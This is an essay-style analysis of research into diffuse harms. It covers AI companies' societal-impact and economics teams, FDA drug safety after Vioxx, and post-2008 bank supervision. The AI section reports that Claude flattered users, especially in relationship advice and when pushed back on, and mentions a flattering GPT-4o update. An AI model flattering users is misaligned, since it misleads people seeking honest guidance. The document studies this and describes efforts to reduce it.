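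Comparing many harms at once would also help. Independent experts could rate each harm for severity, difficulty of measurement and likely embarrassment to a company, and researchers could see which rating best predicted the amount of work on it. The most informative harms would be those that are easy to measure but embarrassing, such as energy use, and those that are hard to measure but embarrass nobody. The experts would have to rate the harms before seeing how much work each had received, because a neglected harm can look impossible to measure when nobody has seriously tried.

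## In-house research on AI's effects on work and society

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay researchers to study effects of AI that no single conversation would reveal. Their web posts on jobs and society, which counts of papers leave out, are the main evidence against the claim that safety teams drift toward visible, measurable harms. The incentive argument depends on whether the findings change anything outside the research groups.

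### Nine people at Anthropic

Deep Ganguli, a former research director at a Stanford AI institute, started Anthropic's Societal Impacts team on his own, before the company had a product. Field (2025), in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, counted nine members in a company of more than 2,000. Ganguli described the job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise. The team chose most of its own projects, but Anthropic had to approve its work. Ganguli met the chief science officer every month and had no regular contact with the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

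Members told Field that executives had always supported them. Press officers stayed with Field throughout the visit, so these statements are weak evidence, but the same people were open about their frustrations. Most wanted more time and staff, and most wanted the company to use their research more in its models and products. Amodei once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying AI's economic effects, not realising that the team was already discussing how to do it. The result was the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

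By March 2026 the team had become part of the Anthropic Institute, led by the company's co-founder Jack Clark. The institute combines Societal Impacts with the Economic Research team and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. Anthropic said the institute's findings would inform how the whole company acts. It also hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economics work to the training of models. Her job seems designed to close the gap the staff had described to Field. The announcement did not mention giving the institute any say over launches.

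### Sorting conversations without reading them

The team's main tool is Clio, which sorts conversations by subject without showing them to the researchers. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title, such as "crossword puzzle hints". Clio discards any group that draws on too few people, and the researchers see only the groups that remain.

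OpenAI's economists work in a similar way. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), no human read the messages in a large 2025 study. Software removed personal information from them, and a model classified each one using up to ten earlier messages as context. To add data on users' jobs and education, the researchers used a data clean room, a closed system that releases only totals for groups above a minimum size.

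These precautions also limit what researchers can learn. A minimum group size protects people with unusual problems by keeping them out of the results, but a chatbot's worst effects may fall on very few users. Researchers can still write a classifier for a rare problem they already suspect, but they are less likely to discover a new one. Classifiers also make mistakes, and staff can check them only against conversations users have agreed to share.

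### What people use the models for

The Economic Index matches conversations to a standard list of the tasks that make up each occupation. Its January 2026 report found more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and Anthropic noted that most of this concentrated use was related to coding. The Index also separates *automation*, where someone hands over a whole task such as translating a document, from *augmentation*, where the person and the model work on it together. Augmentation made up 52% of use on Claude's website, down from 57% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

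In an earlier report, from September 2025, Anthropic found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's population would predict, while people in Nigeria used it only 0.2 times as much. Use per person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. If AI makes workers more productive, a gap like that could widen income differences between countries, and testing a model before launch could not reveal it.

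According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's 2025 study drew on 1.5 million conversations. The summary in Grounding Page's *How People Are Using ChatGPT* reports that about 70% of use was unrelated to work and about 49% of messages asked for information or advice. The study covered only consumer plans. A company that replaces part of its customer service with OpenAI's models would normally use a business product, so the study left out the kind of use most likely to put people out of work.

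### Workers who never appear in the data

Suppose an agency employs ten translators, and after adopting Claude it needs only four. The four work closely with the model, correcting its drafts, so the Index would count every conversation as augmentation. The six who lost their jobs would not appear in it. A high share of augmentation can therefore coincide with heavy job losses. There could also be a high share of automation without any job losses, if people are handing over work that nobody did before.

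Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of up to 20 sessions each. One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. The sample was far from typical, since only 12% of respondents were women and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees. The survey also excluded junior colleagues who did not use Claude.

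The survey also asked about loss of skill, which the conference papers and model reports hardly covered. People who handed over more whole tasks to AI said they were learning from it about as often as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that this does not rule out skill loss, because the answers are self-assessments. Someone who has stopped writing their own code may learn a great deal about managing an AI agent and not notice what they have forgotten. A timed test without AI, repeated after a year, would be much more convincing.

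Researchers need data from outside the AI companies to learn what happens to wages and employment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff judged the effects on the American labour market to be small and somewhat mixed so far. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), two economists at the asset manager Apollo combined outside data with Anthropic's. They used Anthropic's Economic Index to identify the occupations where people use Claude most, and compared pay and employment across 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was larger for the lowest-paid quarter, at 10.7%, and there was no significant effect on top earners.

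Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. This puts a total on a diffuse harm, but the estimate may not survive closer study. Low-paid Americans had unusually fast wage growth just after the pandemic, and a return to normal could look like an effect of AI if it was stronger in the exposed occupations. Still, outsiders could not have made this particular comparison without Anthropic's data, which counts in favour of publishing it.

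### OpenAI's economists and their departures

OpenAI's economic research began closer to its safety work, in a team called AGI Readiness that advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team and reassigning its economists to the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

The company does not publish the size of the group. The suggested citation for its public dataset, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), has nine names, but they include a Harvard professor and people who have left. The group's place in the company is also unclear. A 2025 job advertisement, OpenAI's *Senior Economist*, put it in Global Affairs, the department that deals with governments. A later advertisement, OpenAI's *Economist*, listed it under Finance. The team may have moved, or somebody may have filed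 the post differently.

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms, citing four people familiar with the matter, most of them unnamed. At least two members of the economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, described a tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company in a parting message to colleagues. After he left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as the leading developer of the technology, had to build solutions and not just publish research on problems. A spokesperson told Wired that the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits, and that its scope had grown.

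Two departures from a small group do not prove that anyone suppressed a finding, and Wired did not publish a rejected paper for others to judge. But the complaint is about the kind of pressure one would expect in a department that manages the company's relations with governments.

OpenAI's output has grown since then. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) examines people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and suggests that their jobs could broaden. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced downloadable data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. In June, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme for outside economists to work with it on projects it selects. A small group called Strategic Futures studies how AI might reshape institutions, according to OpenAI's *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, though it too is part of Global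 Affairs.

OpenAI also gives space to less comfortable questions, while keeping some distance from them. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski ask whether AI will leave workers with less control and widen pay gaps. Both work at OpenAI, and the essay is on its website with a note that the views are theirs alone.

Anthropic has published more awkward findings about its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August 2026, its AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. If many employers also reduced the junior share of their hiring, a profession might stop training beginners.

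Candour of this kind is easier for Anthropic than for most companies, because Anthropic already tells the public that extremely powerful AI is coming sooner than many people think. Evidence that its tools are transforming work supports that message and may impress customers. A finding that Claude gives people bad advice is a better test of the company's candour.

### Findings that changed a product

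The best-documented example is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept those from different users, and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on their own life. An automatic grader found flattery in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so at that rate they accounted for about a third of the flattery.

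Claude flattered people twice as often when they pushed back against its first answer. The researchers collected the ways people pushed back and used them to build artificial conversations. During training, the model wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

To test the new models, the researchers gave them the beginnings of real conversations in which older versions had been flattering. Those replies were presented as the new model's own, which makes it harder for the model to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. The finding changed how Anthropic trained a product, but many other things also changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that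 the new training data caused the improvement.

Researchers using Clio also found a network of automated accounts that were producing spam with Claude and that Anthropic's filters had missed. According to Field, the company then improved its detection of coordinated misuse and made Clio part of its routine safety monitoring. This is useful, but spam is an ordinary kind of misuse, and the accounts behind it can be closed.

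Even the study of personal advice leaned somewhat toward what is easy to measure. Anthropic already had a measure of flattery. The researchers say honesty and respect for people's autonomy also matter in good advice but are more nuanced, and the company has only begun to monitor them. Anthropic had only planned tests for high-stakes questions about health, law, parenting and money, although health was the most common subject. In late 2025 Ganguli had told Field that the team had mostly studied clear-cut questions and measurable economic effects, and would now prioritise people's emotional use of Claude. The study appeared five months later, so the team recognised the gap and acted on it without waiting for a scandal at Anthropic, though OpenAI's troubles were by then well known.

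There is no known public example of research on jobs, skills or relationships delaying a launch at either company, or of economic research changing a product. OpenAI's studies of emotional reliance eventually led to a launch test, but only after deaths and lawsuits. There may be cases the companies have not announced, and ordinary product decisions leave few public traces. OpenAI also expects its economists to draw lessons for its products.

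### Publishing data and leaving the remedy to others

Anthropic's *Economics* describes the purpose of the company's economic research as producing reliable data to guide policy. There is a good argument for going no further than providing data. If Claude refused translation work to protect translators, customers would use another model and the translators would be no better off. Governments can tax, retrain workers and pay benefits, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. Few people would want a company's research team to decide which occupations deserve protection.

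The opposing view is that research without authority is symbolic, because it lets a company show concern about a problem while its launches go ahead as before. American employers' equality offices achieved more when someone had the authority to question managers' decisions, and a team of nine with no vote on a launch has little such authority. Executives can also limit the team's independence by reorganising it or withholding approval for a paper.

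Which view is right depends on the harm. A veto over launches would do little about falling wages, because they result from how thousands of employers use many companies' models. For that harm, the researchers mainly contribute data, and Edlich and Slok's paper shows that outsiders will use it. Flattery and emotional dependence, by contrast, come from how one company's model behaves, which that company can change. A government that read about them in a report would act more slowly and know less about how to fix them. Loss of skill belongs partly in each group. An AI company can't decide how employers train beginners, but it can decide whether its assistant asks a student to try the problem first.

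Kwon's argument in his memo that a leading developer has to take responsibility for outcomes is also hard to reconcile with leaving remedies to governments. If developers have that responsibility, findings about harm ought to reach the people who design and release their products. His argument hardly justifies publishing less, and it supports giving researchers more influence over design and release decisions.

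Even publishing data alone is justified only if the company releases bad news as readily as good. Official statistical agencies announce release dates in advance so that people will notice if a figure is missing. An AI company could do the same with a fixed set of measures, including some that might embarrass it, such as how often its models flatter people. It would also have to keep the measures stable, which is difficult while its products change so quickly. Anthropic changed its sampling and added a new classifier for the June 2026 report because chat transcripts no longer captured much of what people did with Claude.

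Letting outsiders choose the questions would help. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a pilot that gave external researchers access to totals from real usage, and OpenAI has a programme for economists. In both cases the company still decides who takes part and what they can see.

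## Drug safety after approval

Outsiders have more power over the study of medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to investigate a drug already on sale, and it can search the health records of more than 100 million people without asking the company for data. Congress provided for both in 2007, three years after the drug maker Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

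### A harm found only in totals

Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of people who took it as more than 80 million. Many had arthritis and were old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway. When one of them had a heart attack, the doctor had little reason to suspect the painkiller, and no examination of the patient could have shown whether it was the cause.

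The harm appeared only when researchers compared groups. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported VIGOR, a trial of high-dose Vioxx against an older painkiller, naproxen. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported APPROVe, which tested whether a lower dose could prevent bowel polyps. The table gives rates per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient followed for one year). VIGOR's heart attack counts come from a later correction.

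| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076 | 2,586 |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Typical time in the trial | 9 months | About 2.5 years |
| Events counted | Heart attacks | Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events |
| Vioxx group | 20 events (0.74) | 46 events (1.50) |
| Comparison group | 4 events (0.15) | 26 events (0.78) |

The Vioxx group in APPROVe had 46 events, compared with about 24 expected at the placebo group's rate. The drug probably caused about 22 of the events, but the patients' files could not show which ones.

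Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. Before then, the drug group had 22 events and the placebo group had 20. Afterwards, they had 24 and 6. But about two-thirds of the increase in the gap between their rates came from a fall in the placebo group's rate, which has no obvious medical explanation. The researchers also chose the 18-month cutoff after seeing the results. Their finding suggested that shorter use was safe, but Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a raised risk in British patients after three months of continuous use.

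Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the authorities. This works for a drug that causes something rare, such as sudden liver failure, because even a few cases look odd, but it works badly for common diseases. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's collection of such reports. The link between Vioxx and heart attacks did not cross the usual threshold for a warning until the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the reports, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the publicity. The search terms listed did not include plain "myocardial infarction", so the search may have missed some earlier reports.

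### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a drug raises the yearly rate of heart attacks from *a* to *b*. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Each group then needs approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a* + *b*) / (*b* − *a*)² patient-years.

Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 would require 7.84 × 0.03 / 0.0001, or about 2,350, patient-years in each group. A one-year trial would need 4,700 patients in all, and a six-month trial twice as many. APPROVe, with just over 3,000 patient-years in each group, was only a little larger than this minimum. Detecting a 50% increase would require more than 7,800 patient-years in each group.

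According to MDedge, most trials used for FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug doubled the risk of heart attack, one would expect five heart attacks among 500 patients taking it for six months, and two or three among 500 patients not taking it. A trial of that size would have at most about a 15% chance of detecting the increase.

Trials may also miss a harm because they are too short, and pooling many short trials does not necessarily replace one long trial. Merck had tested Vioxx on about 5,000 people before approval. An early pooled analysis covered more than 28,000 patients and 14,000 patient-years, which should have been enough to detect a doubling of risk, but it found no significant increase compared with placebo. The patients had spent only about six months each in the trials, on average, and the comparison groups took several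 different treatments. Bresalier and colleagues suggest that the length of treatment or the choice of events to count may explain the discrepancy.

### What Merck did with the warning

The researchers who designed VIGOR foresaw that heart attack rates might differ, because older painkillers make blood less likely to clot and Vioxx does not. They had independent committees assess every suspected heart problem, but planned no separate analysis of the results because the trial's purpose was to count stomach problems. Patients on Vioxx had 0.6 serious stomach complications per 100 patient-years, against 1.4 for those on naproxen. They also had about three extra heart attacks for every four serious stomach complications they avoided.

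The published paper attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of naproxen. VIGOR could not rule this out because it had no placebo group, since leaving people with rheumatoid arthritis without pain relief would have been unacceptable. But naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five to explain the whole difference. A study in 2002 found that naproxen had no effect on heart attack risk.

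The paper also left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), an editorial in the journal that had published VIGOR, reported that at least two of the trial's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Somebody had also deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its submission. Including the three cases raises the ratio of heart attacks between the groups only from 4.25 to 5, so the favourable explanation probably misled readers more than the omission did. But the omission helped the paper suggest that only patients who should have been taking aspirin were in danger.

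*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, says the paper on another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, omitted the deaths of some participants. The paper's first author said Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft.

Merck had the counts, so the sales it stood to lose from the finding explain this conduct better than poor measurement does. In Merck's favour, it paid for APPROVe, let an outside board monitor patients' safety, and withdrew the drug voluntarily when the board recommended stopping the trial. But the purpose of APPROVe was to find a new use for Vioxx, and the decisive evidence of harm was largely a by-product of that search for more customers.

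### The office that approved and the office that watched

The FDA received VIGOR's results in June 2000 and changed the drug's label in April 2002. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in *Drug Safety* (2006) that in this period the FDA's Office of New Drugs both approved medicines and decided what to do if they later proved dangerous. The Office of Drug Safety could only advise it. In 2005 the Office of New Drugs had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the Office of Drug Safety had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. The safety office and its predecessors had had eight directors in ten years.

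More than half of the approving office's money came from drug company fees, which came with deadlines for reviewing new drugs. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) judged the fee programme too focused on speed. The office's situation resembles the two-task model because anyone could check whether a review had met its deadline, but a heart attack the office prevented would leave no record. The institute recommended adding safety goals to the programme and giving the two offices joint authority over drugs already on sale.

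David Graham, a scientist in the safety office, had studied Vioxx with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. The study used the records of 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of them on Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. High doses raised the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death 3.7 times compared with a rival drug, Celebrex, and lower doses raised it 1.5 times. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) told the Senate that managers had pressed for different conclusions and that one had called the study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

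The FDA gave a different account at the same hearing. In *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, Kweder (2004) said on behalf of the Office of New Drugs that colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions and Graham had revised the conclusions voluntarily. The label already advised against long-term use of the high dose, but Graham had already testified that the label change had not reduced high-dose prescriptions at all. In both accounts, managers objected to the recommendation, but the accounts differ on how voluntary Graham's revisions were.

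Kweder also credited the withdrawal to the FDA's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. This is hard to accept for APPROVe, which began enrolling patients in February 2000, before the agency had seen VIGOR's results. GAO found that the FDA lacked the authority to require certain studies after approval. The agency could still press Merck to watch for heart problems in trials already under way, and Kweder said it did.

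Graham also complained that the FDA treated a drug on the market as safe until someone was 95% certain that it was not. That standard suits the question of whether a new drug works, because patients lose little if a useless drug stays off the market. When the same standard is applied to harm, millions of people keep taking the drug while researchers collect the thousands of patient-years of data they need. Hardly anyone had noticed the harm from Vioxx, though Graham estimated that it had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States based on the Kaiser figures, or 88,000 to 139,000 based on the rates in Merck's trials.

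### New powers and a search of health records

The 2007 law gave the FDA three main powers over drugs already on sale (Racoosin, 2025). It can require companies to carry out studies and trials, change labels for safety reasons, and follow a plan for managing a drug's risks. The law also told the FDA to screen its reports of side effects every two weeks and publish possible dangers every quarter. The changes that Formulary Watch described also gave the safety office a clear role in decisions, though not joint authority.

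Congress also ordered a system that would use data on 100 million people to monitor drugs. The FDA built Sentinel, a network of databases held by health insurers and other organisations. An insurer's records show which drugs a patient collected and which illnesses a hospital later treated, so analysts can compare people on a new drug with similar people on an older one. By 2016 Sentinel covered 178 million people.

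Patadia and colleagues tested whether records of this kind would have revealed Vioxx's heart attack risk. In European databases covering 30 million people, they found that users had 4.5 times the normal risk by the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and an agency would have needed another six to twelve months to get the data.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records and a *case-crossover* design, which compares each patient's drug use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use some months earlier. Anything that stays constant, such as sex or family history, therefore cannot distort the result. This design detected the harm within two years of the drug's launch, while a more conventional comparison between patients took three. But a case-crossover study overstates the danger of a drug whose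 sales are rising, because patients are more likely to be taking it in the later period than in the earlier one.

Both teams also knew what they were looking for. An agency that checked 200 new drugs against 50 diseases would make 10,000 comparisons. If every drug were harmless but 2.5% of the comparisons looked bad by chance, the agency would have 250 false alarms to investigate. The records also would not have been the first warning about Vioxx, since the FDA already had VIGOR's results in mid-2000. They could have shown within a year or two that naproxen was an unlikely explanation for those results, but someone would still have needed the authority to act.

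### Have the remedies worked?

*Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes a study of all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 32% had been withdrawn, given a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or been the subject of a safety announcement. Only three of the 123 actions were withdrawals. The first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval, far beyond the end of a typical trial. These figures count the agency's responses, not injuries, so they would be higher if the agency were more watchful.

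The FDA uses Sentinel regularly. Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report that the agency used Sentinel's risk-analysis system to evaluate 133 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 54 had ended in a regulatory decision and 79 were still in progress. A decision can be that no action is necessary, so the 54 concerns may not all have been real dangers. Clearing a drug is also valuable, because a false alarm can frighten patients away from a treatment they need.

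Sentinel can miss some of the worst kinds of harm that Vioxx caused. *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases* explains that insurers' records often miss deaths outside hospital and the causes of death. Someone who dies suddenly at home may just stop appearing in the data. The paper proposes linking the records to the national register of deaths.

The evidence on the 2007 law as a whole is mixed. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026) compared medicines approved before and after the law and found no difference in the time to the first safety action. Among medicines with an action within five years, the action came sooner for those approved after the law. This result is weaker because it leaves out every drug whose problems took longer to emerge or never did. The lack of an overall difference doesn't prove that the law failed, since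 better monitoring would bring actions forward while safer drugs would delay them.

The power to order studies should be judged separately, and the share of ordered studies finished on time would be a better measure of it than the number of orders. An order protects nobody until the company finishes the study, and a company that expects bad results has a reason to delay.

### Which other products could have such a system?

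Sentinel works because someone records both who took a drug and what happened to them, and because comparable people took something else. The FDA can act on the results because companies need its permission to sell a drug. Other medical products meet these conditions fairly well. *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* describes similar American programmes, at varying stages of development, for vaccines, other biological products and medical devices.

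Records of use are better for social media and chatbots than for medicines. A pharmacy records only that a patient collected the pills, while an AI company can log every message. User trials like OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update also provide comparison groups, but they are often short and measure only what people do inside the product. They don't show whether a user later goes into hospital or fails an exam, because hospitals and schools hold those records.

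Linking those files would help researchers study some harms more than others. A hospital admission for psychosis has a date and a diagnosis, so researchers could use a case-crossover design to test whether patients had used a chatbot more heavily in the weeks before admission than earlier in the year. They would have to allow for the possibility that the illness had caused the heavy use. The secure data rooms that OpenAI's economists already use for employment data could protect users' privacy. There would be no hospital or insurance record to link for loss of skill, because it has no date or diagnosis.

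Legal power is the condition most clearly missing. An American company does not need a licence to release a chatbot, so no agency can make a long-term study a condition of keeping it on sale, and research after release remains scarce. Without licensing every product, Congress could require any company with more than, say, 100 million users to invite a random sample of them to share their usage and health records. Researchers whom the company had not chosen could then compare the two.

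## Bank supervision before and after 2008

Researchers could detect the harm from Vioxx because some patients took the drug and others did not. A financial crisis leaves no unaffected group to compare, because it reaches careful banks as well as reckless ones, and then people who have never dealt with either. Before 2008, American supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time to see whether each could survive its own losses. No bank was responsible for the risk that many would fail together, and none had much reason to measure it.

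### Two sound banks

Suppose two banks each have assets of $100 billion, including $40 billion of the same mortgage bond. Each has borrowed $95 billion. The remaining $5 billion is its *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In recent years the bond's price has rarely fallen by more than 2% in a week. A fall of that size would cost each bank $0.8 billion, about a sixth of its capital, so both look safe.

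The first bank then loses money on something else, its lenders want to be repaid, and it sells all its bonds within days. There are too few buyers, so the price falls by 12.5%. The second bank has sold nothing and made no bad loans, but it has lost $5 billion, which is all its capital. Its risk managers had studied price changes in weeks when no large bank was selling. They could not have known that the first bank would have to sell the same bond, because banks do not show each other their books. This was a structural risk, because the danger came from how the two banks were connected and not from a fault of either one.

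Something similar happened on a vast scale in 2007 and 2008, when many institutions held the same kinds of mortgage securities and paid for them with short-term loans. A bank that noticed the danger could have held more capital or fewer of these securities. But its shareholders would have given up profits, while much of the benefit would have gone to other banks and the public. In the two-task model, the employer gained too little from the task to reward it.

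### Value at risk and CoVaR

The 2% estimate is a crude version of *value at risk*, or VaR, the standard measure in banks' risk departments. A bank's 99% weekly VaR is the amount its losses should not exceed in 99 weeks out of 100. From the late 1990s, supervisors let large banks use their own VaR models to set the capital they held against their trading. Reviewers can check a VaR model by counting how often losses exceeded its estimates. But VaR does not show how much a bank might lose in the hundredth week, or how the bank's troubles would affect anyone else.

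Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, proposed a measure of the effect on others. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in a given condition. A bank's contribution to systemic risk is the difference between two such values:

ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the bank is in distress − system's VaR when the bank is in its median state

Here "in distress" means the bank's loss has reached its own VaR. Suppose two banks each have a VaR of $1 billion, and the system's VaR is $20 billion when both have an ordinary week. The system's VaR rises to $30 billion if the first bank loses $1 billion, but only to $21 billion if the second does. The first bank's ΔCoVaR is therefore $10 billion and the second's is $1 billion, although a supervisor who looked only at VaR would treat them alike.

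Using data from the end of 2006, before the crisis, Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link between a firm's own value at risk and its contribution to the system's losses. Size, heavy borrowing, reliance on short-term loans to pay for long-term assets, and booms in asset prices predicted a larger contribution.

CoVaR has two weaknesses. It measures association, so a bank can score highly because it is hit by the same shocks as other banks, even if it causes none of them. It also depends on extreme losses, which are rare, so the estimated risk is low after several calm years, for much the same reason that BP's record looked good before an explosion. Adrian and Brunnermeier tried to correct the second weakness with a forward-looking version based on bank characteristics such as borrowing. At the end of 2006, it would have given a useful but very incomplete warning, predicting a little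 over a third of the systemic risk that appeared in 2007–2009.

### A mandate for the whole system

After the 2008 crisis, governments set up bodies to monitor the financial system as a whole. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The act also created a research office that can demand data from financial firms, and it required annual stress tests, which estimate how much capital the large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession.

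The largest and most complex bank holding companies also have to meet a *capital surcharge*, which the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank and main supervisor of large American banks, describes as an extra buffer. The eight companies subject to it hold about 60% of the banking sector's assets. The reasoning is that a bank whose failure would do more damage should be less likely to fail. Suppose a medium-sized bank has a 1% chance of failing each year, and its failure would cost the economy $100 billion. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. A giant bank whose failure would cost $400 billion has the same expected cost if its yearly chance of failing is 0.25%. If each extra percentage point of capital halves the chance of failure, the giant bank needs two more points than the medium-sized one.

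Unlike a fine, the surcharge money stays in the bank. But the surcharge makes shareholders bear more of the loss if the bank gets into trouble, and it gives managers a reason to make the bank smaller or simpler. The formula scores each bank on features such as size, complexity, links to other firms and reliance on short-term loans from investors. These features are easier to verify than CoVaR, which the formula does not use.

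Banks would have struggled to arrange this among themselves. A public body can demand every bank's figures and see that two of them hold the same bond. If its mandate covers the whole system, it has to consider losses no matter who bears them. It can also impose the cost of extra capital on all the large banks at once, whereas a bank in a voluntary scheme could leave and undercut the rest.

### The stress test of 2009

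The first system-wide stress test came before these laws. In early 2009 investors did not trust the banks' own estimates of their losses. Michael Barr, then at the Treasury and now a governor of the Federal Reserve, describes the test as an improvised attempt to restore confidence (Barr 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*).

From late February to 7 May, more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists assessed the 19 largest bank holding companies, according to Bernanke (2009), in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. These companies held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half its loans. Supervisors gave them all the same two scenarios, one close to forecasts at the time and one more severe, asked each to estimate its losses over two years, and then challenged the estimates. Because every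 bank used the same scenarios, an unusually low forecast of mortgage losses stood out.

The test projected losses of up to $599 billion and found that ten firms needed to raise $75 billion between them, according to press headlines collected by beSpacific. The shortfall was about an eighth of the losses because existing capital and future earnings would cover most of them. The Treasury offered capital to banks that could not yet raise it privately. Without that offer, naming the weak banks might have started the runs that the test was meant to prevent.

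Investors reacted well, and Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley sold billions of dollars of new shares within days. By November nine of the ten firms had covered their shortfalls, while GMAC, a car finance company, needed more public money. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the New York Fed, found in 2010 that investors had largely guessed beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Other government support for financial markets and the end of the recession that June also contributed to the recovery.

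### Examiners who work in the bank

An annual test does not measure what happens between tests. At the largest American banks, *resident examiners* work in the bank's offices for much of the year, read its internal reports and question its managers. The regulator employs them, receives their findings and decides their promotions, so the bank cannot dismiss them for bad news. When they find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that requires managers to address it. Some AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators similar access.

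Large banks had resident examiners before 2008 too. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia, reviewed supervision for the New York Fed and found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up. An examiner who sees the same bankers every day may come to share their view of what is normal. Supervisors can guard against this by moving examiners between banks and running *horizontal reviews*, in which one team checks the same thing at several banks. These reviews can also reveal a shared exposure that no single resident team would recognise as dangerous.

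### Did systemic risk fall?

In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Cook (2026) credits stress tests with making large banks more resilient since 2009. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the 32 large banks in the latest test had common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, equal to 12.8% of their risk-weighted assets at the end of 2025.

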